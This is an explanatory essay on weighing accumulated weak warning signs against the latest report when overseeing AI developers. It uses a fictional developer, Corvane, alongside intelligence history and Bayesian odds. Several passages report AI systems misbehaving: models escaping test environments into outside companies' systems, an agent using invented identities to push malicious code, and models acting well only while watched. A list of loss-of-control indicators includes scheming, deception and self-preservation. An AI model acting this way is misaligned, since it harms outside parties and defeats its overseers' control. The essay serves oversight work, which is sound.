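# How to weigh accumulated weak warning signs against the latest report when overseeing AI developers and deployed AI systems

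## What is a weak warning signal, and who has to add them up?

Regulators, government testing institutes, outside evaluators, company boards and internal safety teams all oversee AI developers or AI systems already in use. These overseers work mostly from reports that arrive over months or years, few of which prove much on their own. People in military intelligence, industrial quality control and the psychology of judgement have long studied how to combine such reports and how much weight to give the newest one, and much of what is known about the problem comes from those fields.

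Suppose a regulator receives one report a month about safety testing at Corvane, a made-up developer. In January Corvane publishes a safety report nine days after the model it covers has gone on sale. In February an outside evaluator gets four days with a new model instead of the promised ten. In March a test for help with cyberattacks drops out of the published results without explanation. A testing manager resigns in April. In May two employees tell the regulator that they waited weeks for an answer to their concerns. The June safety report reuses results from an older version of the model. In July Corvane misses its own deadline for updating its safety policy, and in August it answers only half of the regulator's questions. A second evaluator complains of short notice in September. By October the testing team is a fifth smaller than in January. The regulator's file contains a good innocent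 explanation for each of these ten events.

Then, in November, an outside evaluator spends two full weeks with Corvane's newest model, gets everything it asks for, and finds the testing sound.

How worried the regulator should be in December depends on how often a sound developer produces a record like the first ten months, how easily a failing one could produce a report like November's, and whether Corvane itself changed in between. The regulator can't settle this by relying on the November report alone, though it is the most recent and most thorough, or by counting ten months against one.

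### The basic terms

Each of the ten reports is a weak signal, meaning an observation that is somewhat more likely if something is wrong than if all is well, but is not enough to settle the matter alone. Not all writers use the term this way. The concept comes from Igor Ansoff's work on corporate strategy in the 1970s, and a literature review, *Revisiting Ansoff's Weak Signals*, found several competing definitions and a need for more clarity. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board (2003), which investigated the loss of a space shuttle, used the term for observations that had no direct bearing on the accident but might point to future problems.

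"Somewhat more likely" can be expressed as a likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable a report is if the problem exists than if it does not. Suppose that 30 in 100 developers with failing test programmes publish a safety report late, and 20 in 100 developers with sound ones do. A late report then has a likelihood ratio of 1.5. Reassuring reports have ratios below one. If 90 in 100 sound developers would pass an evaluation like November's, and 45 in 100 failing ones would also pass, the ratio for a pass is 0.5. The November report is therefore the same kind of evidence as the others, but it counts against there being a problem. Its strength depends on how hard the evaluation is for a failing developer to pass.

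The base rate is how often the problem occurs among comparable cases. If one developer in twenty lets its testing slip badly in a given year, the regulator should start at 5% before opening the Corvane file. For real frontier developers this figure is a rough guess, because there are so few of them to compare. The regulator can then calculate how far ten ratios of 1.5 raise that 5%, but the result depends heavily on whether the ten reports are independent of one another.

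A false alarm is a warning about a problem that does not exist. If the regulator opens a formal inquiry in October and finds that the resignation, the delays and the smaller team were coincidences, the warning was a false alarm, even if opening the inquiry was reasonable at the time.

Exposure is the amount of use, testing or observation behind a count of incidents. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026) reports that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs and found three incidents, spread over six runs, in which Claude had got out of a test environment and into the systems of outside organisations. That is about one run in 23,500. Six runs in 600 would be a much higher rate. But 141,006 may be the wrong figure to divide by. The incidents depended on a configuration mistake that left an internet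 connection live, so the relevant exposure is the number of runs in which a model had such a connection, which is presumably much smaller.

Indicator and indication sound alike and mean different things. An indicator is something that the overseer decides in advance to watch for, such as "the developer gives evaluators less time than it promised". An indication is evidence that this has in fact occurred: four days in February instead of ten. Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Risk*, put the two as questions: "What should we watch for?" and "What are we seeing happen?" They took the method from Cold War intelligence services and applied it to loss of control, meaning a state in which human operators can no longer prevent, constrain or reverse what an AI system does. Their list has seven indicators:

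- scheming, the covert pursuit of goals behind an appearance of obedience;
- manipulation of vulnerable users or of operators;
- deception;
- self-preservation, such as avoiding shutdown or correction;
- unauthorised acquisition of resources, such as access or permissions;
- goal misgeneralisation, where a system learns an objective that fits its training but fails elsewhere;
- drift in the model's behaviour over time.

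All seven concern what a system does, so an overseer who used only this list would have nowhere to record any item from Corvane's first ten months.

### Weak signals and tripwires

A tripwire is a single event serious enough to require action by itself. If one of Corvane's AI agents breaks into a hospital network, the regulator can act without consulting the file. *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* (Karnofsky, 2024) uses the word more narrowly, for a capability that would oblige a developer to add strong and possibly costly safeguards. One of its candidates is the ability to guide a non-expert through producing and releasing a chemical or biological weapon of mass destruction. Legislators have set another kind of tripwire, an event that must be reported. California's SB 53 gives frontier AI developers 15 days to disclose a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if the public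 is in imminent danger (Brookings, *What is California's AI safety law*). The European rules allow two days if a model has seriously and irreversibly disrupted critical infrastructure (act legal, *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*).

For some events, tripwires remove the need to add up weak signals, but they are hard to agree on beforehand. *The Fallacy of Unambiguous Warning*, an article on military planning, describes a meeting at which American officers tried to define an unmistakable sign of coming war. Each officer had a definition that the others disputed, and after more than ninety minutes the argument was growing more acrimonious. AI oversight had a similar gap in 2025, when *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues) found no clear thresholds for when a loss-of-control incident should trigger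 an emergency response.

Dangerous capabilities are also hard to measure. Karnofsky pointed out that the tests available when he wrote were far easier than the capabilities they stood in for. A model that fails an easy test is almost certainly far from the tripwire, but a pass is much weaker evidence that the model is near it, because a model may be able to answer questions about pathogens without being able to coach an amateur through a laboratory procedure. His remedy was the "limit eval", the hardest test that anyone could in principle run, but such tests are slow and expensive. Until somebody runs one, the overseer has to treat a pass on the easy test as a weak signal.

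Tkeshelashvili and colleagues proposed a scale of warning levels from 0 to 5 on which several lesser findings can together raise the level. Level 1 covers indications seen only in research or controlled tests. Level 2 covers isolated incidents in real use, or several research findings that converge on one indicator. Level 3 covers a consistent pattern across different deployments. The scale can be hard to apply because it is unclear whether Level 4 needs all of its conditions or just one. In August 2026 the Institute for Security and Technology placed that summer's incidents at Level 2. In one of them, from tests by the UK AI Security Institute, an agent invented online identities to press a software maintainer into accepting malicious code. The analysts matched this incident to three indicators, and the description of Level 4 includes "convergence of three or more indicators in a single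 case". But it also includes widespread incidents and measurable harm, which were absent.

### Two things to watch, and who sees them

The Corvane file is about a developer's conduct: whether it keeps its promises, tests properly, discloses what it finds and listens to its staff. The evidence about a deployed system's behaviour is separate, and consists of incidents, test results and user complaints. A system can misbehave even though its developer was careful, or run for a year without trouble because a careless developer was lucky. The incident count can even rise because the developer's conduct has improved, for example if it starts to log near misses that it used to ignore.

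Outside overseers learn about a developer's conduct largely from documents the developer writes. AI Safety Newsletter's *California's SB-53 Passes the Legislature* explains that under SB 53, developers publish a safety framework and review it every year, publish a transparency report with each new frontier model, and every three months send the state's Office of Emergency Services an assessment of the catastrophic risks from their internal use of models. Companies that sign the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI send a Safety and Security Model Report to the EU's AI Office before putting a model on the market, according to ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025). AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* notes that the Code also requires evaluations by qualified independent outsiders. The European Commission has been able to demand information, or access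 to a model, since 2 August 2026, according to the timetable in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

Employees are the main source of warning signs that the company does not edit. The California Legislature's *Artificial intelligence models*, an analysis of SB 53, lists stronger protection for staff who report safety violations among the bill's main provisions. Boards and internal safety teams see more than any regulator, and sooner, but they are part of the organisation they are judging.

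The developer of a deployed system usually sees warning signs first because it holds the logs. Somani and colleagues found that detection relied on tests before release and developers' own monitoring, with limited checking by independent evaluators. They also warned that a model may behave differently in a test than in use. Regulators mostly receive incident reports. According to act legal, the European template for these reports requires any patterns from monitoring after release that the provider can reasonably connect with the incident, including data on near misses. Regulators therefore learn of some weaker signals, but only after a serious incident has happened. The California Legislature also provided a channel for members of the public to report critical safety incidents. Complaints about anything milder normally go to the company.

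Ten documents from one company are a weaker basis for judgement than ten documents from ten sources, and NASA is the standard example. Vaughan, in *System Effects*, compared the losses of the shuttles Challenger in 1986 and Columbia in 2003. Both followed years of recurring damage that everyone at the agency knew about. A formal review, adversarial and open to all, examined the engineering risks before each flight. But the reviewers depended on the project groups for both the data and the analysis, so they ratified the groups' view that the damage was acceptable. An outside safety panel was independent but inspected infrequently. A regulator who reads what Corvane sends is in much the same position as the reviewers, and an evaluator who visits for two weeks in November is in a position like the panel's. Shields, in *The Epistemic Value of Cautionary Tales*, concluded from the same accidents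 that an organisation must account for missing signals as well as amplify faint ones, so the file should also record when signals are missing.

### The latest reading, the average and the trend

People who say "the record looks fine" may be referring to the latest reading, the average or the trend. The latest reading is the most recent report or measurement, considered without earlier ones. The average is the level over the whole period. The trend is a sustained direction of change across successive readings.

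Suppose a deployed chatbot normally gives 5 unsafe answers per 10,000 conversations, and five monthly checks find 3, 4, 6, 8 and 4. The latest reading, 4, is better than normal. The average is 5, which is normal. A straight line fitted to the five readings rises by 0.6 a month, which suggests that things are getting worse. A board could be briefed honestly with any one of these results, and its impression would depend on which one it heard.

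If the same numbers came in reverse order, 4, 8, 6, 4 and 3, the average would be unchanged because it ignores order, but the fitted line would fall by 0.6 a month instead of rising by 0.6. A fitted line takes order into account but is sensitive to the first and last readings. Fitted to the first four readings alone, it rises by 1.7 a month, and adding the single good result in month five cuts that by almost two thirds. With only five readings, the statistical uncertainty on the slope of 0.6 is itself about 0.6, so chance could easily have produced it.

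### Forgetting the record, and missing a change

An overseer can make the mistake of disregarding such a record in favor of the latest reading. Vaughan (1997), in *Targets for Firefighting Safety*, found this mistake in the years before the Challenger accident. The shuttle's booster rockets relied on rubber O-rings to seal their joints, and flights came back with damaged rings. Engineers traced the damage to a cause, such as a piece of lint, and corrected it. Several flights then came back undamaged, and everyone concluded that the problem was solved. Vaughan called these signs of danger followed by signs that all was well "mixed signals", and the Corvane file follows the same pattern.

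Vaughan described two other ways in which the warnings came to seem less serious. In January 1985, after three nights at around 20 degrees Fahrenheit, a shuttle flight produced the worst ring damage yet. The engineers had no proof that cold had caused it and thought such weather unlikely to return, so nobody hurried to collect temperature data. From the middle of that year the rings eroded on every flight, and the engineers took the regularity as a sign that they understood the joint. Each decision to fly looked unremarkable by itself. Vaughan started from a known disaster, so her account doesn't show how many organisations accumulate similar warnings and come to no harm.

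The opposite error is to keep trusting a record, good or bad, after its subject has changed. In July 2026 OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to the Institute for Security and Technology, OpenAI disclosed that the weakness the models used was not new, and that earlier models had met the same obstacle and given up. Anyone reassured by those earlier attempts was relying on accurate observations of different models.

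The risk with Corvane is being unfair to a company that has fixed its problems. It may have hired a new head of testing in October and doubled the budget, in which case the first ten reports describe a programme that no longer exists. The regulator can check whether Corvane made changes like these. If it didn't, the November report is one good result from the same company that produced the ten earlier ones.

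## What did intelligence services learn about old evidence and the latest report?

During the Cold War, military intelligence services had a problem much like that of Corvane's regulator. They had to judge whether a hostile state was preparing to attack from a stream of fragmentary information, most of which had an innocent explanation. Cynthia Grabo, who worked in American intelligence from 1942 to 1980, spent most of her career on this problem. For 25 years she was a senior researcher for the Watch Committee, an interagency group that met at least weekly to look for signs of a coming attack. She wrote a classified textbook on the subject in the early 1970s, and a shortened public version appeared as *Anticipating Surprise* (Grabo, 2002).

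Her main claim is that warning is "cumulative, not merely current". She used "warning" to mean a judgement that an attack was probable, delivered to somebody who could act on it. She thought the most common mistake was to assume that the latest information is the most important, and that collecting information faster would therefore produce better warnings.

### Why the newest report can mislead

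A large attack takes weeks or months to prepare. The attacker has to call up reservists, move divisions and stockpile fuel and ammunition, and these are the steps outsiders are most likely to see. Much of the best evidence therefore arrives early, and an analyst who reads only this week's reports will miss it.

A later report can also make sense of an older one that looked doubtful or even ridiculous when it arrived, if somebody has kept it. Grabo wrote that when the newest report does matter most, this may be only because it confirms something an analyst has held for months. Old news that arrives late can matter too. If an analyst learns today that a country called up reservists two months ago, the item is too stale for a daily bulletin, but it means that preparations have gone further than anyone knew.

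Her third reason is the lull before an attack. Once the troops and supplies are in place, an army can do the remaining steps out of sight: staff conferences, inspections, the issue of ammunition and the final order. Analysts would say that "warning ran out for us", typically ten days or two weeks before the attack. A daily bulletin with nothing new to report then gives the impression that the danger has passed.

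The lull can be long because an army that is ready can wait. Grabo cites Barton Whaley, a historian of military deception, who found that of 162 operations with a set date, about 44% started late, 5% early and 51% on time. Bad weather and administrative problems were the most common causes of delay. Silence from an army already in position is therefore about as likely if the attack is still coming as if the leaders have dropped it, so its likelihood ratio is close to one. Troops going home would be much stronger evidence that the leaders have dropped the attack.

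The way agencies divided the work made things worse. The analysts who wrote daily reports left out many possible signs because each was too weak, too old or too secret, or didn't make a good story. In a crisis they had no time to reread last month's files. The night duty officer had the most recent information but had probably never seen the earlier reports.

### The indications chronology

Grabo's main tool was a dated list that she called an indications chronology. She considered it more useful than any other method, and gave the work involved as the main reason why so few people kept one. An analyst builds it as follows:

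1. Enter every event, report or rumour that might be a sign of hostile preparations, or that is simply abnormal. A possible connection is enough, and nobody has to prove it at this stage.
2. File each item under the date when it happened, whenever the report of it arrived.
3. Keep the entry short, note the source, and mark anything doubtful or unconfirmed.
4. Add significant actions by one's own side and its allies, since the other side may be reacting to them.
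5. Read the list in order, look for things that began at about the same time, and ask what earlier decision could account for them.

The second step matters most because reports arrive with very different delays. Reports of a change in a country's propaganda and of a secret call-up of reservists may reach the analyst two months apart and look unrelated. If both events began in the same week, they may come from a single decision.

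The Corvane file shows what difference this can make. Suppose that the regulator goes back to its sources, asks when each thing happened, and gets these answers:

| When it happened | When the regulator heard | Entry | Source and reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | February | An evaluator gets four days instead of ten | Evaluator, with emails |
| February | May | Two employees raise concerns and wait weeks for an answer | Employees, unconfirmed |
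| March | March | A cyberattack test drops out of the published results | Corvane's own report |
| March | September | A second evaluator gets very short notice of a visit | Evaluator, with emails |
| March | October | Most of the departures from the testing team | Corvane's staff figures |
| April | April | The testing manager resigns | Public announcement |
| July | July | The regulator sends 80 questions and allows three weeks | The regulator's own action |
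| August | August | Corvane answers half of the questions | Corvane's letter |

The reports about Corvane arrived between February and October, with more bad news in most months. But sorting them by when the events happened puts five in February and March, with the manager's resignation soon afterwards. That looks more like one bad event early in the year, perhaps a budget cut or a rushed launch, than a decline that was still going on in the autumn. The regulator can now ask Corvane specifically what happened in February. The August letter also looks less evasive given that the regulator had demanded 80 answers in three weeks.

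Grabo also wanted agencies to keep their files on past crises for decades. For ten years hardly anyone asked for the American studies of how the Soviet Union had crushed the Hungarian revolt of 1956, but people suddenly wanted them in the summer of 1968, when Soviet troops were around Czechoslovakia.

### Why a checklist doesn't produce a warning

In about 1948, American agencies began writing indicator lists, which set out the steps that an enemy would or might take before a war. The lists grew long, with a dozen or more entries for mobilisation alone. Grabo helped write such lists and thought that the people who wrote them learned a great deal about how an adversary would go to war. But she insisted that ticking off the items had never produced a warning and never would.

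Even a major crisis involves only a small fraction of the steps on a full list, and intelligence services see only a fraction of those. An analyst who waits to see most of the listed steps will still be waiting after the attack. Every crisis also includes developments that nobody had thought to list.

A tally also gives every sign equal weight. For each sign, Grabo wanted analysts to ask how often it had occurred in peacetime and how likely it would be if no war were coming. The second answer is the denominator of a likelihood ratio. States alert a few regiments fairly often, but they practically never order full national mobilisation or give field commanders authority over nuclear weapons unless they expect to fight, so either of those last two steps can outweigh many weaker signs.

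A box may be empty because the step has not happened or because nobody was in a position to see it, and Grabo wanted analysts to record these separately. She told them to avoid the phrase "we have no evidence that" when they had little chance of getting the evidence. If Corvane's regulator has heard no staff complaints since May, it should find out whether the two employees who complained still work at Corvane.

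The early lists also sorted steps by how long before a war they would come. Analysts gave this up because real preparations did not follow that order. In 1968 one Soviet regiment reportedly received its combat ammunition, normally a last-minute step, on 9 May, more than three months before the invasion of Czechoslovakia began on 20 August.

### Czechoslovakia, Hungary and Romania

The Czechoslovak case is Grabo's fullest example of a lull. In 1968 Soviet leaders feared that the communists were losing control of Czechoslovakia. They mobilised units, sent them to the border on 7 and 8 May, and kept them ready there for more than three months. By about 1 August the build-up looked complete, and American intelligence concluded that the Soviet forces were ready to invade. Then the two governments reached a shaky political agreement. No invasion came, and American analysts began to put less stress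 on the Soviet ability to launch one. But the troops had not left, and supplies were still moving. The troops crossed the border on the night of 20 August.

Grabo argued that the agencies already had excellent evidence but withheld judgement in the hope of something more definite. When she later asked a senior officer why nobody had been willing to call an invasion probable, he said they were afraid of being wrong. She conceded that the date was hard to explain even afterwards. The Soviet army may not have been ready on 1 August, in which case the Americans saw a lull partly because they had misjudged its preparations.

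November's report on Corvane is better evidence than that agreement was, because the evaluator examined the testing itself. But the regulator can ask whether the conditions behind the earlier worries are still there, as analysts should have done in August 1968. If the testing team is still a fifth smaller, that reason for worry remains despite the November report.

The Hungarian revolt of 1956 broke out suddenly in late October, and the Soviet Union compressed all its military preparations into a few days. Grabo called it one of the rare cases in which warning analysis is more or less the same as reading current reports, because there was no long build-up to piece together. An overseer would face the same kind of crisis if an AI model broke out of its test environment without any earlier sign.

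The latest event can also make people too alarmed. Many of the officials most surprised by the invasion of Czechoslovakia became the most worried that Romania would be next. One senior official said that the agencies had been wrong not to assume the worst about Czechoslovakia and must now do so for Romania. But there was almost no sign of Soviet troops gathering on the Romanian border, and no sign of any moving into Bulgaria. The military evidence was close to the opposite of what it had been before the August invasion, yet the worry lasted a long time. Grabo saw the same pattern after other intelligence failures: for a while, reports that nobody would normally have passed on went straight to the most senior officials. A regulator that has just dealt with something like the Hugging Face break-in of July 2026 could easily become too alarmed about an unrelated developer in the same way.

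### Hindsight and false alarms

Critics of the method complained that it treated every odd event as ominous and connected to every other. A chronology can encourage this by putting events side by side merely because they happened in the same week. Grabo accepted that the complaint was fair when an analyst had included everything available. But she answered that after a crisis, people nearly always judge that more of the information was relevant than they had thought at the time.

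The historian Roberta Wohlstetter had already raised an objection to that answer in *Pearl Harbor: Warning and Decision* (1962), using the terms "signals" and "noise" from communications engineering. American officials had many signals of a Japanese attack in 1941, but these were buried in noise, a mass of reports that pointed to other targets such as South-East Asia or the Soviet Far East. It became obvious which reports were the signals only after the attack. A historian who knows the outcome can pick out a clear trail to Pearl Harbor, but could probably have found an equally clear one to the Soviet Far East if Japan had attacked there instead.

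Grabo's account of the Cuban missile crisis fits this objection rather well. From early 1962, perceptive analysts noticed anomalies in Soviet behaviour, but the connection with Cuba became apparent only months later. The group studying Berlin and the group studying Latin America worked largely apart. Better pooling of their evidence might have helped, but it would also have given both groups more noise.

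She wrote that "while not all anomalies lead to crises, all crises are made up of anomalies". The second half is about how often anomalies appear when a crisis is coming. An analyst looking at a list of anomalies needs to know how often such a list ends in a crisis. That depends on how many lists came to nothing, which she doesn't report.

In the 1978 article *Analysis, War, and Decision: Why Intelligence Failures Are Inevitable*, the political scientist Richard Betts argued that failures recur because the evidence is ambiguous and leaders read it through their own expectations. He argued that new procedures can't remove either cause, and they can create problems of their own. If analysts always assume the worst, leaders face frequent and expensive alarms and stop listening. If an agency appoints somebody to argue against the majority, colleagues soon treat the dissent as a ritual. A correct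 warning can also look wrong, because the enemy may see the defenders prepare and call off the attack.

Israel's experience in 1973 is the standard example of an alarm that made the next one harder to believe. In the spring, the army's command responded to signs of an Egyptian attack by raising its readiness and calling up some reservists. The head of military intelligence had thought war unlikely, and when no attack came, he appeared to have been right. In the autumn, Egyptian forces massed along the Suez Canal again, under cover of an exercise, and military intelligence again judged war unlikely. Egypt and Syria attacked on 6 October, before Israel had finished mobilising. Historians still disagree about whether Egypt meant to attack in May and put it off.

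This case suggests that giving old evidence more weight is not enough. The Israeli analysts did use the record, and the earlier build-ups that had ended without war were real evidence that a build-up need not lead to one. Their mistake was in how they explained the record. According to Grabo, the Israelis assumed that Egypt would not start a war it could not win. Egypt's president, Anwar Sadat, had calculated that even a military failure could get him the political result he wanted. Each build-up that ended without war seemed to confirm the Israeli assumption, but the same thing would have happened if Egypt's leader had been waiting for a better moment. *The Fallacy of Unambiguous Warning* draws on the same war, and on Pearl Harbor, to argue that leaders who wait for certainty run a grave risk.

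False alarms had worn down other governments before. Hitler is said to have postponed his 1940 attack on Western Europe 29 times. Hans Oster, the deputy head of German counter-intelligence, secretly told the Dutch about nearly every date, including the final one. By then the Dutch had heard so many warnings that they did not alert their forces. In the autumn of 1969, American analysts forecast a major North Vietnamese offensive in Laos for eight weeks in a row. They still believed the forecast when they dropped it, but their readers were losing patience. The offensive came in February.

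Grabo concluded that analysts should say whether an attack is probable and avoid predicting the day. A forecast with a date becomes a false alarm as soon as the date passes without an attack. But a forecast without a date is hard to prove wrong, a drawback she did not dwell on.

### How well did the method work?

Grabo's book is an experienced practitioner's account of cases she chose, nearly all of them crises in which somebody attacked or the threat was real. She reports that the most accurate judgements often came from a minority of analysts. This may be true, but she does not say how often a minority gave a warning and nothing happened. She was also defending her own profession, which she felt others undervalued.

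She mentions two attempts to quantify old evidence after the event. One applied Bayes' theorem, a rule for revising odds as each new item arrives, to the reports available before China entered the Korean War in late 1950. By mid-November, it gave odds of 3 to 1 in favour of a major intervention. A similar exercise on Cuba gave odds of more than 3 to 1 against strategic missiles in mid-September 1962. The odds were even by the end of the first week of October, about a week before the Americans found the missiles. Both exercises suggest that the accumulated weak reports contained more information than officials got from them at the time. But both used cases with a known outcome, and neither tested how often the same procedure would have raised the odds of something that never happened.

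Successes are even harder to count. In a 1987 pamphlet, *Warning Intelligence*, Grabo pointed out that usually nobody can prove a good forecast prevented a disaster, and that an event that doesn't happen attracts no attention. People in the field also haven't agreed on what counts as warning. Proctor (2023), in *(Re)defining Warning*, found that American agencies had used the word "warning" inconsistently over the years.

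In *Beyond the binary*, Ikani (2025) proposes placing warning cases on a continuum instead of sorting them into successes and failures. Her typology judges each case on three dimensions. The analytical dimension covers how accurate and timely the assessment was, the process dimension covers how well it reached the people who needed it, and the political dimension concerns the decision-makers who received it.

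The Korean War shows why these need separate marks. On 15 November 1950, eleven days before the main Chinese offensive, an interagency committee gave a warning of Chinese intervention that Grabo considered substantial. Nobody halted the American advance or prepared defences, so she regarded the whole effort as a failure. On Ikani's scheme, the analysts would get fair marks and the commanders poor ones. The analysis before Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine was better still. According to The Cipher Brief's *Why Correct Intelligence Often Fails*, American agencies identified the likely invasion and its timing and said so in public, but the policy response did not match the warning. An overseer of AI developers could review its own work under the same three headings. If its staff had noticed Corvane's troubles by June but the memo never reached anyone with authority, a better method of weighing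 evidence would not have helped.

### What carries over to AI developers

The record-keeping methods apply to AI oversight almost unchanged. A regulator, a board or an outside evaluator can file reports by when the events happened, keep old ones, record its own actions and distinguish "it didn't happen" from "we couldn't see". These practices don't require an enemy, and they also counter the habit of judging by whatever came in last, which psychologists have since studied in experiments.

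Other parts of the doctrine assume an enemy. Grabo told analysts to presume that the adversary was trying to surprise them, that they could see only a small part of what it was doing, and that unusual actions resulted from decisions already taken. Those assumptions are sensible for an army massing on a border. But a developer's testing can get worse without anyone deciding that it should, because a manager leaves, the launch date is moved up and the remaining staff are tired. A closer comparison than the Soviet general staff is NASA in the years before the Challenger accident, when each decision to fly looked unremarkable. A regulator who looks for a secret plan at Corvane may invent one, and a company treated as a hostile power will probably tell the regulator less. The question about February should therefore leave open the possibility that nobody decided anything.

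The lesson about lulls also applies poorly to AI developers. An army goes quiet because it has finished the visible work and is hiding the rest, but a careless company has no similar reason to go quiet before an accident. Several months without bad news about Corvane would normally be mild evidence that things had improved, unless the news stopped because worried employees had left or evaluators were no longer invited. Some AI systems resemble Grabo's adversary more than their developers do, because a model that detects a test may behave well only while the test lasts.

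Finally, an invasion shows whether the warning was right, while a slow decline in a company's testing may never produce an event that does. The burden of acting on a warning also differs. Grabo reported that most warning analysts would rather alert their leaders several times in error than miss one attack. That rule is hard to follow when each alert may mean calling up reservists, as it did in Israel. It is easier for a regulator, which can begin with a letter to Corvane about February.

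## How do many weak signals combine into one probability?

The rule for combining reports is Bayes' theorem, which is easiest to use with odds. Odds compare the chance that something is true with the chance that it isn't, so a probability of 20% is odds of 1 to 4, and 50% is even odds. To take account of a new report, an overseer multiplies the odds by the report's likelihood ratio:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

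The new odds then become the old odds for the next report.

Turing's wartime paper *The Applications of Probability to Cryptography* (2015) calls this the factor principle and illustrates it with figures that Turing admitted were probably wrong. Suppose that one man in five dies of heart failure, and that two-thirds of those men die in bed, compared with a quarter of the men who die of other causes. For a man who died in bed, the odds of heart failure start at 1 to 4. The likelihood ratio is two-thirds divided by a quarter, or about 2.7. Multiplying the starting odds by this ratio gives odds of 2 to 3, or a probability of 40%.

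### The Corvane calculation

Suppose Corvane's regulator lowers its base rate for failing test programmes from one developer in twenty to one in fifty, or 2%, which is odds of 1 to 49. Each of the ten bad reports has a likelihood ratio of 1.5, and for the moment the regulator treats them as independent. Together they multiply the odds by about 58, giving 58 to 49, a probability of about 54%. November's good evaluation has a ratio of 0.5, which halves the odds and lowers the probability to about 37%. An overseer who used only the November report would start at 2% and end at about 1%.

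Logarithms turn the multiplication into addition. If each report's score is ten times the base-10 logarithm of its likelihood ratio, each bad report adds about 1.76 points and November's evaluation subtracts 3, so November cancels fewer than two of the bad reports. On this scale, zero means even odds, and a base rate of 2% gives a starting score of −16.9. The ten bad reports raise the total to +0.7, and November's evaluation lowers it to −2.3.

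Zlotnick's *A Theorem for Prediction*, written for his colleagues at the US Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) in 1967, describes a laboratory exercise that also uses a ratio of 1.5. One box holds red and blue poker chips in the proportion 60 to 40, and another in the proportion 40 to 60. A gambler draws chips from one box without knowing which it is, putting each chip back. After 12 red and 8 blue chips, the odds are about 5 to 1 that this is the mostly red box. After 56 red and 44 blue, they are well over 100 to 1. The odds depend on the surplus of red chips over blue, which has grown from 4 to 12. Someone who looked only at the share of red, which has fallen from 60% to 56%, would think the longer record was weaker evidence.

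A regulator's file may contain only the warning signs, not the reassuring evidence. The ratio of 1.5 for a late safety report is based on 70 in 100 failing developers and 80 in 100 sound ones publishing on time, so an on-time report has a ratio of 0.875. Five on-time reports together have a ratio of about 0.5, the same as November's evaluation. If Corvane published five other reports on time that year and nobody added them to the file, the probability before November should have been about 38% instead of 54%.

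The order of the reports doesn't change the result. If the good evaluation had come in January, the regulator's estimate would have dropped to 1% first and then climbed to the same 37%. The newest report gets no extra weight for being new. This holds only if the developer's state stayed the same, so if Corvane repaired its testing in October, the dates matter. The regulator must also judge each ratio given the reports it has already counted, a condition the psychologist Ward Edwards set out in a study for the US Air Force, *Nonconservative Probabilistic Information Processing Systems* (Edwards, 1966). The ratio for the tenth report is its probability given a failing developer and the nine earlier reports, divided by its probability given a sound developer and the same nine reports.

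### How much the base rate matters

Ten independent reports multiply the odds by 58 whatever the starting point, but the final probability still varies enormously with the base rate.

| Base rate | After the November report alone | After the ten bad reports | After all eleven reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2.6% | 75% | 60% |
| 2% | 1.0% | 54% | 37% |
| 0.2% | 0.1% | 10% | 5% |

A regulator who starts with a 0.2% probability that Corvane is failing should still think it is probably sound after ten months of bad news. If only one developer in 500 is failing, most files like this one will be about sound developers, because there are so many more of them.

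Edwards didn't expect the starting odds to matter much in a military warning system, because so much information would come in that it would outweigh almost any starting figure, perhaps within five minutes. Zlotnick found the opposite when he reanalyzed the evidence from before the Cuban missile crisis. American agencies had collected a huge amount, but it covered comparatively few subjects, and few separate items remained after he merged overlapping reports. He started at 10 to 1 against strategic missiles in January 1962, and nine months of intelligence brought him to even odds. Six independent reports of ratio 1.5 would have changed the odds by more than that. An overseer with a file like Corvane's is in Zlotnick's position, so its choice of base rate needs as much scrutiny as the reports.

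Zero is the one starting probability to avoid. Schweitzer pointed out in *Bayesian Analysis for Intelligence*, an account of the CIA's later work, that once an analyst gives a hypothesis a probability of zero, no later evidence can raise it above zero. A board makes this mistake when it considers misconduct at its own company impossible.

### Reports that overlap

Suppose an employee leaks a memo about cuts to Corvane's testing. A newspaper reports it, and five websites repeat the story. If the memo has a likelihood ratio of 2, a regulator who starts at 2% should move to about 4%. A regulator who counts the six articles as separate reports will double the odds six times and reach 57%, although five of the articles contain nothing new.

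Zlotnick's rule was to count events instead of reports, because otherwise heavily covered events would outweigh more significant ones. Several reports of one event could only make him more confident that it had happened. He also treated repeated broadcasts on one propaganda theme as a single item. *The Sino-Soviet Border Dispute*, Fisk's 1972 article about another CIA trial, gives the example of two analysts who describe the same diplomatic contact in different words. The coordinator should enter that contact only once.

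The regulator groups reports that trace back to the same first-hand witness or document, and gives each group one ratio. If a second newspaper has seen the memo itself, the memo is less likely to be a forgery, so the group's ratio can rise a little.

The regulator then asks whether different groups share a cause. The dated list of events at Corvane suggested one, since six of the ten reports concern things that happened between February and April. The half-answered letter in August is almost no evidence, because the regulator had asked for so much. That leaves the spring trouble, January's late report, June's reused results and July's missed deadline. Four ratios of 1.5 multiply to about 5, which raises a base rate of 2% to about 9%. November's evaluation then lowers it to 5%. The regulator may think six reports show that the spring trouble was serious, and give that group a ratio of 3. The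 probability before November is then 17%, still far below the 54% from counting all ten reports separately.

Reports can overlap even if nobody copied anybody and no single event caused them all. *Bayes' Theorem for Intelligence Analysis*, a second article by Zlotnick, describes a large power that threatens a small neighbour for weeks and then moves troops to the border. The troop movements are weaker evidence of an invasion than they look, because by then the analyst has already given up the idea that the large power will leave its neighbour alone. The remaining peaceful explanation is heavy pressure short of war, and a government applying such pressure would also move troops. The ratio for the troop movements is therefore close to one.

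The same thing can happen with Corvane. Suppose that a fifth of sound developers are overstretched, which makes them late and disorganised although their testing still works. They produce each kind of bad report 30% of the time, as failing developers do. The rate is 17.5% for other sound developers and 20% for sound developers overall, so the first bad report has a ratio of 1.5, as before. But each further report makes it more likely that Corvane, if it is sound, is overstretched. The ratio falls to 1.4 for the second report, 1.15 for the fifth and 1.01 for the tenth. Together, the ten reports multiply the odds by 4.9, about as much as four independent reports would. More such reports could never raise the total above 5, because failing and overstretched developers produce them equally often. To tell the two apart, the regulator needs a different kind of evidence, such as an inspection of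 the testing itself.

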